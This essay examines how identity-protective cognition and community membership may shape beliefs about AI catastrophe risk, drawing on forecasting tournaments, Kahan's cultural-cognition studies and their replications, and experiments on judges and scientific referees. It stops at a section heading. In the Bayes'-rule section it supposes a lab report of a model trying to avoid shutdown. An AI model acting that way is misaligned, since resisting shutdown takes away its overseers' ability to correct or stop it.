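# Identity-protective cognition and community membership in beliefs about AI risk

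## The disagreement about AI risk and the groups that hold it

People who think seriously about advanced AI disagree greatly about how likely it is to end in catastrophe, and their estimates tend to follow the community they belong to. One proposed reason is identity-protective cognition, which means assessing evidence in a way that protects one's standing in a valued group. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan developed the idea to explain public disputes over risks such as climate change. A person whose friends, salary and reputation all come from a group that treats AI as an emergency has something to lose by deciding that the danger is small, as does a person whose colleagues regard talk of extinction as science fiction if they decide that it is large. Either person might read the evidence a little unfairly without noticing, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from a fair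 reading that led to the same conclusion.

An experiment in April and May 2023 brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who mostly were not. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, which means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the sceptical one, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Many participants did not credit even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). A larger tournament in 2022 had also ended with little convergence after extensive debate, according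 to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*.

The 2023 study raised the question of how much of what people believe about AI comes from explicit argument, how much from worldviews they struggle to put into words, and how much from "potentially non-epistemic factors", meaning motives other than getting the answer right.

### The communities

In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides. Some belong to organised movements with their own money and meeting places, and others to professions whose members share little beyond their line of work.

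The rationalists are a movement that grew up around a few blogs, mainly LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. They study probability and cognitive bias to reason better, and many of them regard future superhuman AI as the most important danger there is. Their best-known research organization is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, whose leaders expect human extinction if AI development continues on its present course.

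Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, using evidence and explicit reasoning, and then to do it with their money or careers. The movement began in Oxford philosophy circles in the late 2000s and first focused on global poverty. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has put more than $530 million into reducing risks from AI since 2016, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. Justen works at a journalism centre that the same funder supports. Not all members share the funder's priorities. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that effective altruists ranked AI risk as a less promising cause than several others.

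Neither community started out worried about AI. In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted to reach the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, as fast as possible; Justen quotes him calling this "the Interim Meaning of Life". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published a harsh critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, and four years later his organisation made AI risk an official focus. People at the centre of this debate have therefore changed their minds greatly, but they took years to do so, and Karnofsky at least changed his alongside many other leading effective altruists. His case is consistent both with an honest response to new arguments and with members of a group gradually adopting the same view together.

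Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems. They publish at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and more and more of them work for companies. Justen reports that 71% of new AI doctorates go into industry and 20% into universities, compared with a roughly even split in 2011. Researchers have no shared position on catastrophic risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The rest could not have been resisting that argument out of bias, because they had not encountered it.

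AI ethics researchers concentrate on harms that AI systems already cause, such as racial bias in sentencing software. The neighbouring field of AI safety tries to keep AI systems under human control and to prevent large-scale accidents. Both fields took shape from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). The ethics field has had two main conferences since 2018, FAccT and AIES, and institutions such as the AI Now Institute. Many of its members think that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting today.

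Policy professionals work in governments, legislatures and think tanks, and have to turn other people's forecasts into rules. Their party doesn't reliably predict their position. In July 2025, Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren both opposed a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Some policy professionals also distrust putting a number on catastrophe. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, illustrates the problem with a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have stars on three more. A person could reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident to be of rolling a star, and 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up. On this account, most uncertainty about AI is ignorance of this kind, which a single probability hides.

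Superforecasters are generalists with top records in tournaments that score predictions about world events such as elections and wars. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made the term famous, is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2023 study. According to *About FRI*, the institute assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters on subjects such as AI progress and nuclear risk. In the 2022 tournament, according to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of deliberation. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

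### Where they overlap

These groups overlap, and in places they are hardly distinct. Of about 540 LessWrong users who said in 2023 whether they were effective altruists, 28% said yes and another 35% said "sorta". About 16% counted themselves part of the forecasting scene, and a similar share worked or studied in AI. Open Philanthropy staff and the wider effective altruist community referred the domain experts (people who work on AI or AI risk) in the worried half of the 2023 study. Expert opinion on AI risk therefore often comes from people who also belong to one of the movements.

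Members of the same community can still disagree. Former OpenAI staff founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021, reportedly over safety concerns, and it has clear ties to both effective altruism and LessWrong. Justen describes it as a flashpoint within AI safety. People close to Yudkowsky tend to see it as another hypocritical company racing towards disaster, while people close to Open Philanthropy tend to see it as a cautious developer that may prevent one.

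The sharpest divide is between the fields of AI safety and AI ethics. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed the call, but many people in AI policy objected strongly. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described the reaction as showing a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between those most concerned about present harms and those most concerned about future ones. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from the two fields by how they treat the other field. About 95% did not engage with it at all, while 59 papers tried to build common ground and 32 tried to discredit it.

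Co-authorship shows a similar gap. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. This is weaker evidence of tribalism than it looks, because people mostly write papers with others who work on the same problem, so the figure would be high even without ill feeling. About half of the authors with two or more papers had also used the vocabulary of both fields. The two fields are better described as separate and silent toward each other than as openly hostile. Still, this separation means that a researcher can spend years in one field without having to answer the other's best arguments.

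### Bayes' rule in odds form

To say whether someone has responded properly to an argument, there has to be some standard of a proper response. The usual one is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The prior is the probability a person gives the claim before seeing new evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence has no bearing on the claim.

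Suppose Ann puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and Ben puts it at 1%. A laboratory reports that one of its models tried to avoid being shut down, and they agree that such a report is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Under Bayes' rule, Ann's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%, and Ben's rise from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. The gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to about 40, even though both followed the rule and agreed on the strength of the evidence.

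By the same arithmetic, someone in the 2023 study who started at 0.10% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to reach 25%. The sceptics' median moved as if they had seen evidence with a ratio of 1.2, and the worried group's as if they had seen evidence with a ratio of 0.75. This is only a rough translation, since medians describe groups rather than individuals. Eight weeks of argument moved each side slightly towards the other, but the gap was so large that this barely narrowed it.

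### Why estimates might stay put

Robert Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, proved that two rational people must have the same estimate if they start from the same prior and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this result and the usual doubts about applying it, which are that real people rarely share a prior and that it is hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. Since the camps on AI risk keep disagreeing, at least one of Aumann's conditions must fail, and the main explanations for the disagreement differ over which one.

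Perhaps the failure is in rationality. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to serve some goal other than reaching a true belief. In identity-protective cognition, that goal is to stay in good standing with a group. In terms of Bayes' rule, it distorts the likelihood ratio. Suppose Ann hears a good argument that advanced AI will be easy to control. With nothing at stake, she would give it a ratio of one third, which would lower her estimate of the risk from 20% to about 8%. But everyone she works with would be dismayed if she changed her mind, so she finds flaws in the argument, gives it a ratio of 1, and stays at 20%. She is sincere, and would report 20% even in an anonymous survey.

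Ann may instead do the sum correctly, arrive at 8%, and keep saying 20%. Her reasoning is sound, but she misreports her estimate. The social penalty for updating is what a person loses in standing, work or relationships by changing a belief or saying so, and it can keep public estimates the same while private ones change. Anonymity should help in this case because it removes the penalty for candour.

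People can hold different priors without any of them being at fault. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants began from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones. People who start that far apart can hear the same arguments, give them the same weight, and finish nearly as far apart as they began. But this doesn't explain where the priors came from. If Ann took hers from the people around her when she was twenty, the group may have shaped her view long before the argument started. That influence would not necessarily be bias, because following well-informed friends is often a sensible way to learn.

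Sorting, in which people join or leave groups because of what they already believe, explains how estimates can line up with communities without the communities changing anyone's mind. The *EA Survey* provides some direct evidence of sorting. When it asked effective altruists whether they would have got involved if the movement had not worked on the causes that interested them at the time, 31.5% thought they more likely would not have, while 57.2% thought they at least probably would have. These answers are guesses about a hypothetical and concern causes in general, so they cannot show how many people joined because of AI. The organisers of the 2023 study chose its two groups because they disagreed, so the link between group and estimate in that study is not evidence that membership shapes belief. Sorting also does not explain the stasis, and has to work together with one of the other accounts.

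All of these could be true at once, of different people or of the same person.

### An explanation that fits every camp

Both sides already explain each other's views in this way. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues the chains of reasoning that speakers offer in debates about AI risk. Six pessimistic speakers said that researchers and institutions engage in denial or self-censorship because the risks are unsettling. An optimistic speaker attributed fear of extinction to male status anxiety, saying that clever men feel threatened by a cleverer machine. Justen finds echo chambers and status signalling in every AI tribe. None of this bears on who is right about AI. A belief that protects someone's standing may still be true, and if motive were enough to discredit an estimate of the risk, it would discredit high and low estimates alike.

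The pressure to protect an identity may not be equal in every group. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that it is stronger for AI safety people, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history, which is hard to give up. A superforecaster, the reader argued, loses very little by raising their estimate from one in a thousand to two or three per cent. The point about AI safety people is persuasive, especially for those who also draw a salary from the cause. But the reader seems to underestimate what superforecasters could lose. Their reputation rests on starting from how often similar things have happened before and discounting long theoretical arguments. To raise their estimate sharply because of such an argument, they would have to set aside the habit that earned them the title.

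## How identity-protective cognition works

Dan Kahan tried to turn speculation about what people stand to lose by changing their minds into a theory that surveys and experiments could test. He began with an older theory from anthropology.

### From cultural theory to two scales

In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky published *Risk and Culture*, a book about why societies fear some environmental and technological dangers and overlook others. Their cultural theory of risk holds that a dispute about danger is partly a dispute about how people should live together. Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* divides the theory into two claims. The first is that beliefs about danger support ways of life, because people who think an activity harms everyone feel entitled to restrict it and to blame whoever does it. The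 second is that people tend to notice a danger when believing in it supports the way of life they prefer. For example, someone who admires private enterprise has a reason to doubt that factories are damaging the environment, since believing it would invite regulation, while someone who thinks commerce makes society unequal and selfish has a reason to believe it.

Douglas classified ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves, and "grid" is how much rank, sex, age or office determines what a person may do. In the early 1990s Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, turned this scheme into survey questions, with a separate set for each worldview. Later researchers found that answers within a set were often inconsistent with one another, and that the same person could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian,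 in which case the theory makes no definite prediction about that person.

Kahan and his collaborators measured each dimension with one scale, so everyone has a single position on each. The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale measures whether a person thinks that goods, duties and authority should follow social rank and fixed roles, or that such distinctions should not count. People at the hierarchical end agree that the push for equal rights has gone too far, and people at the egalitarian end agree that society would be better off if wealth were spread more equally. The individualism–communitarianism scale measures whether a person thinks that people should look after themselves without collective help or interference, or that society should secure its members' welfare even if this limits their choices. The full questionnaires have 13 and 17 items, and a later short form has six for each scale.

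Together, the scales form four quadrants. Kahan illustrates the hierarchical and individualist quadrant with the Marlboro Man, the cowboy from the cigarette advertisements, who resents outside interference with his ranch but runs it as a strict hierarchy of ranch hands, wives and children. He would probably worry little about his cattle's effect on the climate but a good deal about social deviance. A general measure of how timid or bold people are would miss this pattern, because he is wary of some risks and careless of others.

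Douglas complained that the questions felt American. Kahan suspects they would work badly if translated directly, but thinks different questions could measure the same outlooks in each society. A similar caution applies to AI risk, because a rationalist in Berkeley and a superforecaster who thinks her alarmist could easily give the same answers about welfare and equal rights. There is therefore little reason to expect these two scales to separate the camps. The mechanism might still apply, but people would be protecting their standing among rationalists or forecasters rather than among egalitarians or hierarchists.

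Another cultural theorist, Steve Rayner, held that worldviews belong to institutions, so people take on the outlook of the place they are in and drop it when they leave. Kahan doubts this, but he proposed testing it by moving people at random between places such as universities and trading floors and seeing whether their fears change. Random assignment would rule out sorting, since people normally choose institutions that suit them.

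Kahan also disagreed with Douglas and Wildavsky about why beliefs match ways of life. They gave a functional explanation, in which people hold certain beliefs about danger because those beliefs sustain the group. Many social scientists distrust such explanations because they seem to credit groups with intentions. Kahan attributed the match to individuals pursuing their own ends, including the good opinion of people they depend on. Their beliefs come to fit the group's way of life without anyone intending that result.

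Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, applied this idea to the white-male effect, the tendency of white men to report less fear of various hazards than women and members of minorities do. In a study of 1,800 people, the influence of race and sex on perceived risk depended on worldview. Kahan and his colleagues traced the effect to white men with hierarchical and individualistic outlooks, who were sceptical of danger when critics called activities central to their identity harmful. This is hard to explain by anything that all white men share. But the survey recorded people's beliefs without observing how they evaluated evidence, so hierarchical white men might follow different news from everyone else and reason well from what they see.

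### From a claim to a belief

In Kahan's account, the process starts before anyone looks at evidence. A factual claim must first acquire a meaning for a group, so that accepting or rejecting it marks a person as a member or an outsider. Few claims acquire such a meaning. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) point out in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that Americans are not polarised over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones give off dangerous radiation.

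The group meaning of a risk can be fairly arbitrary, as an experiment on the Zika virus suggests. Kahan's research group reports on the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* page that Americans who read neutral information about the virus did not divide along cultural lines. Those who read material linking it to global warming did, and the two sides switched positions when comparable material linked it to illegal immigration. The researchers measured how people felt about the virus, so the experiment is better evidence that a risk can acquire a group meaning than that this meaning changes how likely people think the harm is.

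Once people see a claim as opposed to their group, accepting it can threaten their standing in that group. An ordinary citizen's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, so Kahan thinks it can be rational for an individual to protect that standing.

People can avoid an unwelcome belief by doubting the person who presents it. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed about 1,500 American adults the portraits and credentials of fictional scientists, whose posts and honours would normally qualify them as experts. Participants read an extract from each scientist's book and decided whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The researchers varied only the position he took. When he wrote that climate change was an established danger, people with egalitarian and communitarian values were over 70 percentage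 points more likely than hierarchical individualists to accept him as an expert. When he wrote that the evidence was unsettled, hierarchical individualists were over 50 points more likely to accept him.

These effects are very large, and they would compound. Someone who counts scientists as experts only when they agree with them will later find it easier to recall experts on their own side. If asked what most scientists think, they may sincerely report that most agree with them. Kahan and his co-authors proposed this selective recall to explain why their participants also disagreed about what most scientists think. They measured judgements of expertise directly in the experiment but inferred the role of memory. Not all of the gap need be bias, since a person who is already confident that a danger is small has some legitimate reason to doubt a stranger who says it is large.

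People can also scrutinize evidence unequally when they examine it for themselves. Someone who likes the apparent conclusion can accept a first impression, while someone who dislikes it checks the work for flaws and quite often finds one. Each check may be competent, but the person's preference biases the decision about when to stop checking.

### The skin-cream problem

Kahan, Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic tried to catch people doing this with numbers. In spring 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a small table of data to interpret, and measured their numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with quantities, on a scale from 0 to 9. Some participants read that medical researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes by giving it to one group of patients and not to another. In one version, the results looked like this:

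| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to choose whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better than those who did not, or more likely to get worse. Many people compare 223 with 75 and conclude that the cream works, since most of those who used it recovered. This ignores the untreated patients. Others compare 223 with 107, which ignores the fact that the cream group was more than twice as large. The correct method is to compare rates:

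with the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = 223 / 298 = 74.8% got better

without it: 107 / (107 + 21) = 107 / 128 = 83.6% got better

So patients who used the cream did worse. The researchers chose the numbers so that both shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Other participants saw the same numbers with the two column headings swapped. In that version the cream worked, and both shortcuts led to the wrong conclusion that it didn't.

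The remaining participants saw these numbers as data about gun control. The rows now stood for cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public and cities that had not, and the columns counted the cities where crime had gone down or up. Again there were two versions, depending on the headings:

| Heading over 223 and 107 | What the shortcuts suggest | What the rates show | Whose politics the correct answer suits |
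|---|---|---|---|
| Crime decreased | The ban reduces crime | Crime fell in 74.8% of cities with a ban and 83.6% of those without, so cities with a ban did worse | Conservative Republicans |
| Crime increased | The ban raises crime | Crime rose in 74.8% of cities with a ban and 83.6% of those without, so cities with a ban did better | Liberal Democrats |

A liberal Democrat who gets the version in the upper row sees a pleasing answer at a glance and has no reason to look further. A conservative Republican with the same table sees an irritating answer and has a reason to look again, but this only helps if he is good enough with numbers to find the mistake. Kahan and his co-authors therefore predicted that the two parties would disagree most among their most numerate members. They contrasted this with what they called the science comprehension thesis, the common view that the public fights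 over risks because it understands evidence poorly. If that were right, numerate partisans should disagree less.

Overall, 59% of participants answered wrongly, which is worse than chance. In the skin-cream versions, politics made no meaningful difference and numeracy helped, at least among the top tenth of scorers, 75% of whom answered correctly. In the gun versions, only 57% of the top tenth did. In the researchers' statistical model, highly numerate partisans (those with seven correct answers on the numeracy test) showed a gap in correct answers of 45 percentage points between people whose politics fit the correct answer and people whose politics conflicted with it. Among partisans with three correct answers on the test, the gap was 25 points.

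In the working-paper version of the study, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues report that when the data showed that the ban raised crime, highly numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely to recognize this than less numerate ones. When the data showed that the ban reduced crime, highly numerate liberals had a 32-point advantage over less numerate ones. With unwelcome data, the advantage shrank to 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, neither of which the researchers could distinguish from zero. These results also rule out the explanation that people ticked their party's answer without looking at the table. If they had, the less numerate would have done as well as the numerate whenever the correct answer was welcome.

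The evidence that people favoured their own side was strong, but the evidence that numerate people did so more was much weaker. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could have been as low as 4. Only about a tenth of the sample, roughly 110 people spread over four versions of the problem, scored seven or more for numeracy. Unexpectedly, people of average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed the ban raising crime than when they showed the opposite. Kahan and his colleagues suggest that many people of all outlooks expected a ban to fail, which would mean that ordinary expectations influenced the answers alongside political loyalty.

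### The replications

Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman presented an early challenge in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017). Their participants were biased in general, but the numerate ones were no more biased than the rest. When asked to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, numerate participants were more likely than others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. If this result holds up, numerate people go wrong mainly because they don't work out the unwelcome answer themselves, and they can recognise it when someone shows it to them.

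Kahan objected to Ballarini and Sloman's statement in their abstract that they had failed to replicate his effect. Brandt, a psychologist who wrote a guest post on Kahan's website, explained the problem with that claim. Ballarini and Sloman had recruited 66 students, of whom 1% were conservative, and gave each of them several problems, while Kahan's participants had each solved one. Giving each person more problems makes it easier to compare problems but doesn't make up for the lack of conservatives. The statistician Andrew Gelman published the emails that followed on his blog as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). Ballarini agreed that "replication" was the wrong word. Sloman conceded that the sample could have been larger and more conservative, but he stood by the report and added that the pattern they found was the opposite of Kahan's. Gelman agreed with Kahan about the wording.

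Kahan and Peters also wrote a formal reply, *Rumors of the "Non-Replication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are Greatly Exaggerated*. They argued, correctly, that the challengers' study lacked the statistical power to support its conclusion, and they reported a new study of 1,596 people that found the effect again, though a replication by the original team is less persuasive than one by independent researchers.

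*Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem to 746 people, mostly British, but replaced the gun ban with a stricter entry policy for immigrants at risk of radicalisation, and party loyalty with Kahan's two worldview scales. Participants' positions on either scale helped to predict which version they would read correctly, so the bias also appeared in Europe and on a different topic, though not by a wide statistical margin. More numerate participants were neither more nor less polarised than the others, but the study could have missed a modest difference. The researchers had planned for 1,600 participants and ran out of money, and everyone had spent ten minutes researching the topic beforehand. The average participant also got 5.4 of the 7 numeracy questions right, which made it hard to distinguish very numerate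 participants from competent ones.

Emil Persson and four co-authors ran a larger test, with an analysis plan and strict criteria fixed in advance, and did not find good evidence for the effect (*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, 2021). People favoured answers that suited their ideology, but in some of the data this bias was unrelated to numeracy, and where numeracy did matter, the bias appeared only among the most numerate. The philosophical paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists this result among the failures to find the effect, while other researchers count it as mixed.

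By this time, Kahan and his colleagues were answering failed replications by arguing that small or convenience samples do not contain the normal range of American citizens. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed their study to meet this objection. They used a panel that represents the US population, confirmed with one of the original authors that it was representative enough, and recruited 2,355 people, about twice the original number. Participants saw the original figures presented as data on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

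People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, and 8.1 points more likely after the researchers controlled for participants' existing beliefs about the policy. Numerate people were more accurate, and their estimated advantage was almost exactly the same whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, participants with below-median numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the data suited their politics, compared with only 2 points for those above the median, but this difference was not statistically significant.

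This is the best single test so far, and its result goes against Kahan's claim about numeracy. The result also fits most of the earlier studies, which Stagnaro and colleagues count as one independent success (an Australian study on climate change), six failures and three mixed results. Three years earlier, Connor and colleagues had given a much more favorable summary, listing four successful replications, including Kahan and Peters's own. The summaries probably differ partly because they define "motivated numeracy" differently. Connor and colleagues use the term for the political bias in reading the table, whereas Stagnaro and colleagues reserve it for the claim that numeracy makes the bias worse. A study that found only the bias could therefore count as a success for Connor and colleagues but not for Stagnaro and colleagues.

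The bias itself does not always appear. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) tested 1,114 people on similar problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them. This is surprising given how bitterly the two parties fought over these measures, and it suggests that a politically charged topic is not always enough to trigger the effect.

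### What survives

Polarisation by group has replicated well, including in studies by critics, on several topics and in more than one country. The effect is probably smaller than the 2017 figures suggest, although the studies measured it differently. A nine-point bias in how people read one table would not by itself sustain the gap between a camp that puts the risk from AI at 20% and one that puts it at 0.12%. To do that, the bias would have to act repeatedly, affecting which authors people read, which experts they trust and which arguments they check. The 2011 results make this plausible, since group identity affected judgements of who is an expert much more than judgements about a table.

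The claim that skill increases bias is less well supported. Kahan's other evidence for it includes an abstract from the Cultural Cognition Project, which reports that Americans who score higher on a standard test of open-minded thinking are more politically divided over climate change. But this is a correlation between a trait and an opinion, and people who think hard about different information can come to disagree without being biased. Experiments that tested for the bias directly have mostly not found more of it in skilled people.

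This matters for AI because nearly everyone in the dispute is good with numbers. The evidence that clever people are better at deceiving themselves is now weak, so it does little to explain the deadlock. Cleverness is not a safeguard either, since the numerate participants in Stagnaro's study made fewer mistakes than others but favoured their own side by about as much. Training in a particular field may reduce this bias more than general skill does, as Kahan's later study of judges suggests.

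## Whether expertise protects against it

The experiments on skin cream and gun control tested members of the public, few of whom evaluate clinical trials or crime policy for a living. Many of the people who disagree about AI risk are specialists in AI or forecasting. The findings may not apply to them, because years of practice could teach people to ignore whatever is irrelevant to their work, including how their friends would react to their conclusions.

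### An experiment on judges

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, gave two legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one problem, a law forbade people to leave junk or other debris in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Participants read one of two accounts of who the defendants were, though this does not affect whether a water container counts as junk. Half read that the defendants were aid workers who had put the water out for people entering the country illegally, and half read that they were construction workers who meant to drink it while building a border fence.

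In the other problem, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre. Participants decided whether he had a defence if he did not know the leak was illegal. In one version the centre gave out information on abortion services, and in the other it counselled women on alternatives to abortion.

Among the public, 77% of hierarchical individualists ruled against the aid workers, but only 41% ruled against the construction workers. Egalitarian communitarians leaned the other way, at 52% and 74%. Most judges and lawyers agreed that the containers were not debris and that the officer had broken the law, whoever the parties were. The researchers then estimated how much more likely participants were to find a violation when that ruling suited their worldview, averaged over both problems:

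| Group | Effect of worldview, in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ± 6 |
| Law students | 12 | ± 14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ± 14 |
| Judges | −5 | ± 12 |

The same participants also rated how serious various risks to society were. Judges and lawyers divided by worldview on climate change and the legalisation of marijuana much as the public did, so legal training had evidently not made them fair-minded about everything. Lawyers resisted the bias about as well as judges, so a habit of neutrality acquired on the bench probably does not explain the resistance.

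Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to professional judgment, the habits of mind that people acquire through training and experience in a specialised task. They drew on Howard Margolis, who studied why experts and the public disagree about risk. In his account, experts recognise a pattern before they start to reason. A doctor has to see which few diseases a patient might have before she knows what tests to order. Experts still use conscious reasoning to review their successes and failures and correct the patterns they rely on. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn had described something similar in lawyers, which he called "situation sense". A lawyer who reads about the police officer recognises a familiar question about ignorance of the law and pays little attention to abortion, but she has no such stock of cases about marijuana.

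The evidence of resistance to bias is stronger for judges than for lawyers. The results were 20 times more probable if judges had no bias than if they had a 10-point bias, but less than three times more probable than if they had a 5-point bias. For lawyers, the margin of error is wide enough to include the nine-point bias that Stagnaro's team later found in the public's reading of data tables. The study also cannot show that training produced the resistance, because people were not randomly assigned to legal careers, and those who could not put their politics aside may have been less likely to become judges. The judges also knew that the researchers were studying legal reasoning, and they lost nothing by ruling against their own side.

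Two earlier studies make it less clear that expertise protects judges. Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci showed judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters crime. Politics influenced the students' rulings on whether a court should admit this evidence, but not the judges'. When asked whether the research should settle the constitutionality of the death penalty, both groups answered in line with their politics. Kahan and his colleagues reply that the constitutional question properly involves moral judgment. That is fair, but the result also fits the idea that judges' resistance to political bias weakens when a question leaves more to their discretion. In another study, by Andrew Wistrich and two colleagues, judges were more willing to accept a medical-marijuana claim from a married accountant than from an unemployed man on probation. The judges' political views made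 no difference, and Kahan's team points out that the accountant's medical evidence was also stronger.

### Scientists judging evidence

Kahan and his colleagues thought their findings gave some reason to doubt that politics distorts climate scientists' work, but acknowledged that studying the scientists themselves would provide better evidence. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Scientists & identity-protective cognition?*, Kahan also described how the protection might fail if members of a field converge on a claim because accepting it has become a mark of basic competence, whether or not it is true.

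The judges study is very hard to apply to AI. The judges' political identity threatened to bias them, but their professional identity pushed them toward the neutrality expected of a good judge. For someone who works on AI risk, the group whose approval is at stake may be the professional group itself.

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested scientists in roughly this position. He sent a fictitious paper to 75 guest reviewers of a journal that championed behaviourist psychology, and received 67 reviews. The paper described an experiment on rewarding children for schoolwork. Behaviourists favoured such rewards, while their critics argued that children lose interest once the rewards stop. All the referees read the same introduction and method, but Mahoney varied the results by swapping two sets of labels and data, so that the rewards appeared either to help or to do harm.

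Referees rated the method on a scale from 0 to 6, giving it an average of 4.2 when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they contradicted it. One referee who saw welcome results called the paper "a very fine study", while another who saw unwelcome results did not know where to begin with its problems. The average recommendation fell from accepting the paper with moderate revisions to rejecting it or demanding major ones.

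The manuscript also contained a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. It described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. The mistake was noticed by 10 of the 14 referees who read unwelcome results, 3 of the 12 who read welcome results, and 5 of the 14 who saw no results. Unwelcome results may therefore have made referees look harder, more than welcome results made them careless. But the groups were very small, and the referees who saw no results had one fewer clue, because the results table showed twelve children.

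Mahoney's referees also differed from the judges and lawyers in how little they agreed with each other, whatever training they had in judging methods. They predicted that their agreement about the quality of the method would score 0.69 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual score was 0.03.

Reviewers can also mark down a method because of its results even when they have no obvious side to defend. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a paper. Those who read the version reporting no difference between treatments found more errors and scored the methods lower. Mahoney's two versions both reported clear effects, so a general preference for positive findings would not explain his result, but his referees may simply have disbelieved what they read. The size of such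 effects is also uncertain. A later preregistered field experiment with dummy submissions found a smaller bias than most earlier work had, according to *Discover* magazine.

Jonathan Koehler's 1993 experiment used scientists with much more obvious loyalties. He recruited people who were active in defending or discrediting parapsychology, the study of supposed powers such as extrasensory perception (ESP), and asked them to review the methods of a fictional ESP study. Half read that the study had found evidence for ESP, and the other half that it had found evidence against it. Both groups rated the methods more highly when the result agreed with their views, and the effect was considerably larger among the sceptics.

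Researchers usually treat this as confirmation bias, because Koehler varied whether the result fitted what people already believed, not what they stood to lose by accepting it. As the Cultural Cognition Project points out, these beliefs were also central to membership of two opposing groups, and the participants had spent years promoting them. Sceptics had some legitimate reason to suspect a study that supported ESP, since its result could be right only if much established science were wrong. This may be why their bias looked larger. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that the side with the stranger belief is the more biased one.

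### How experts explain failed predictions

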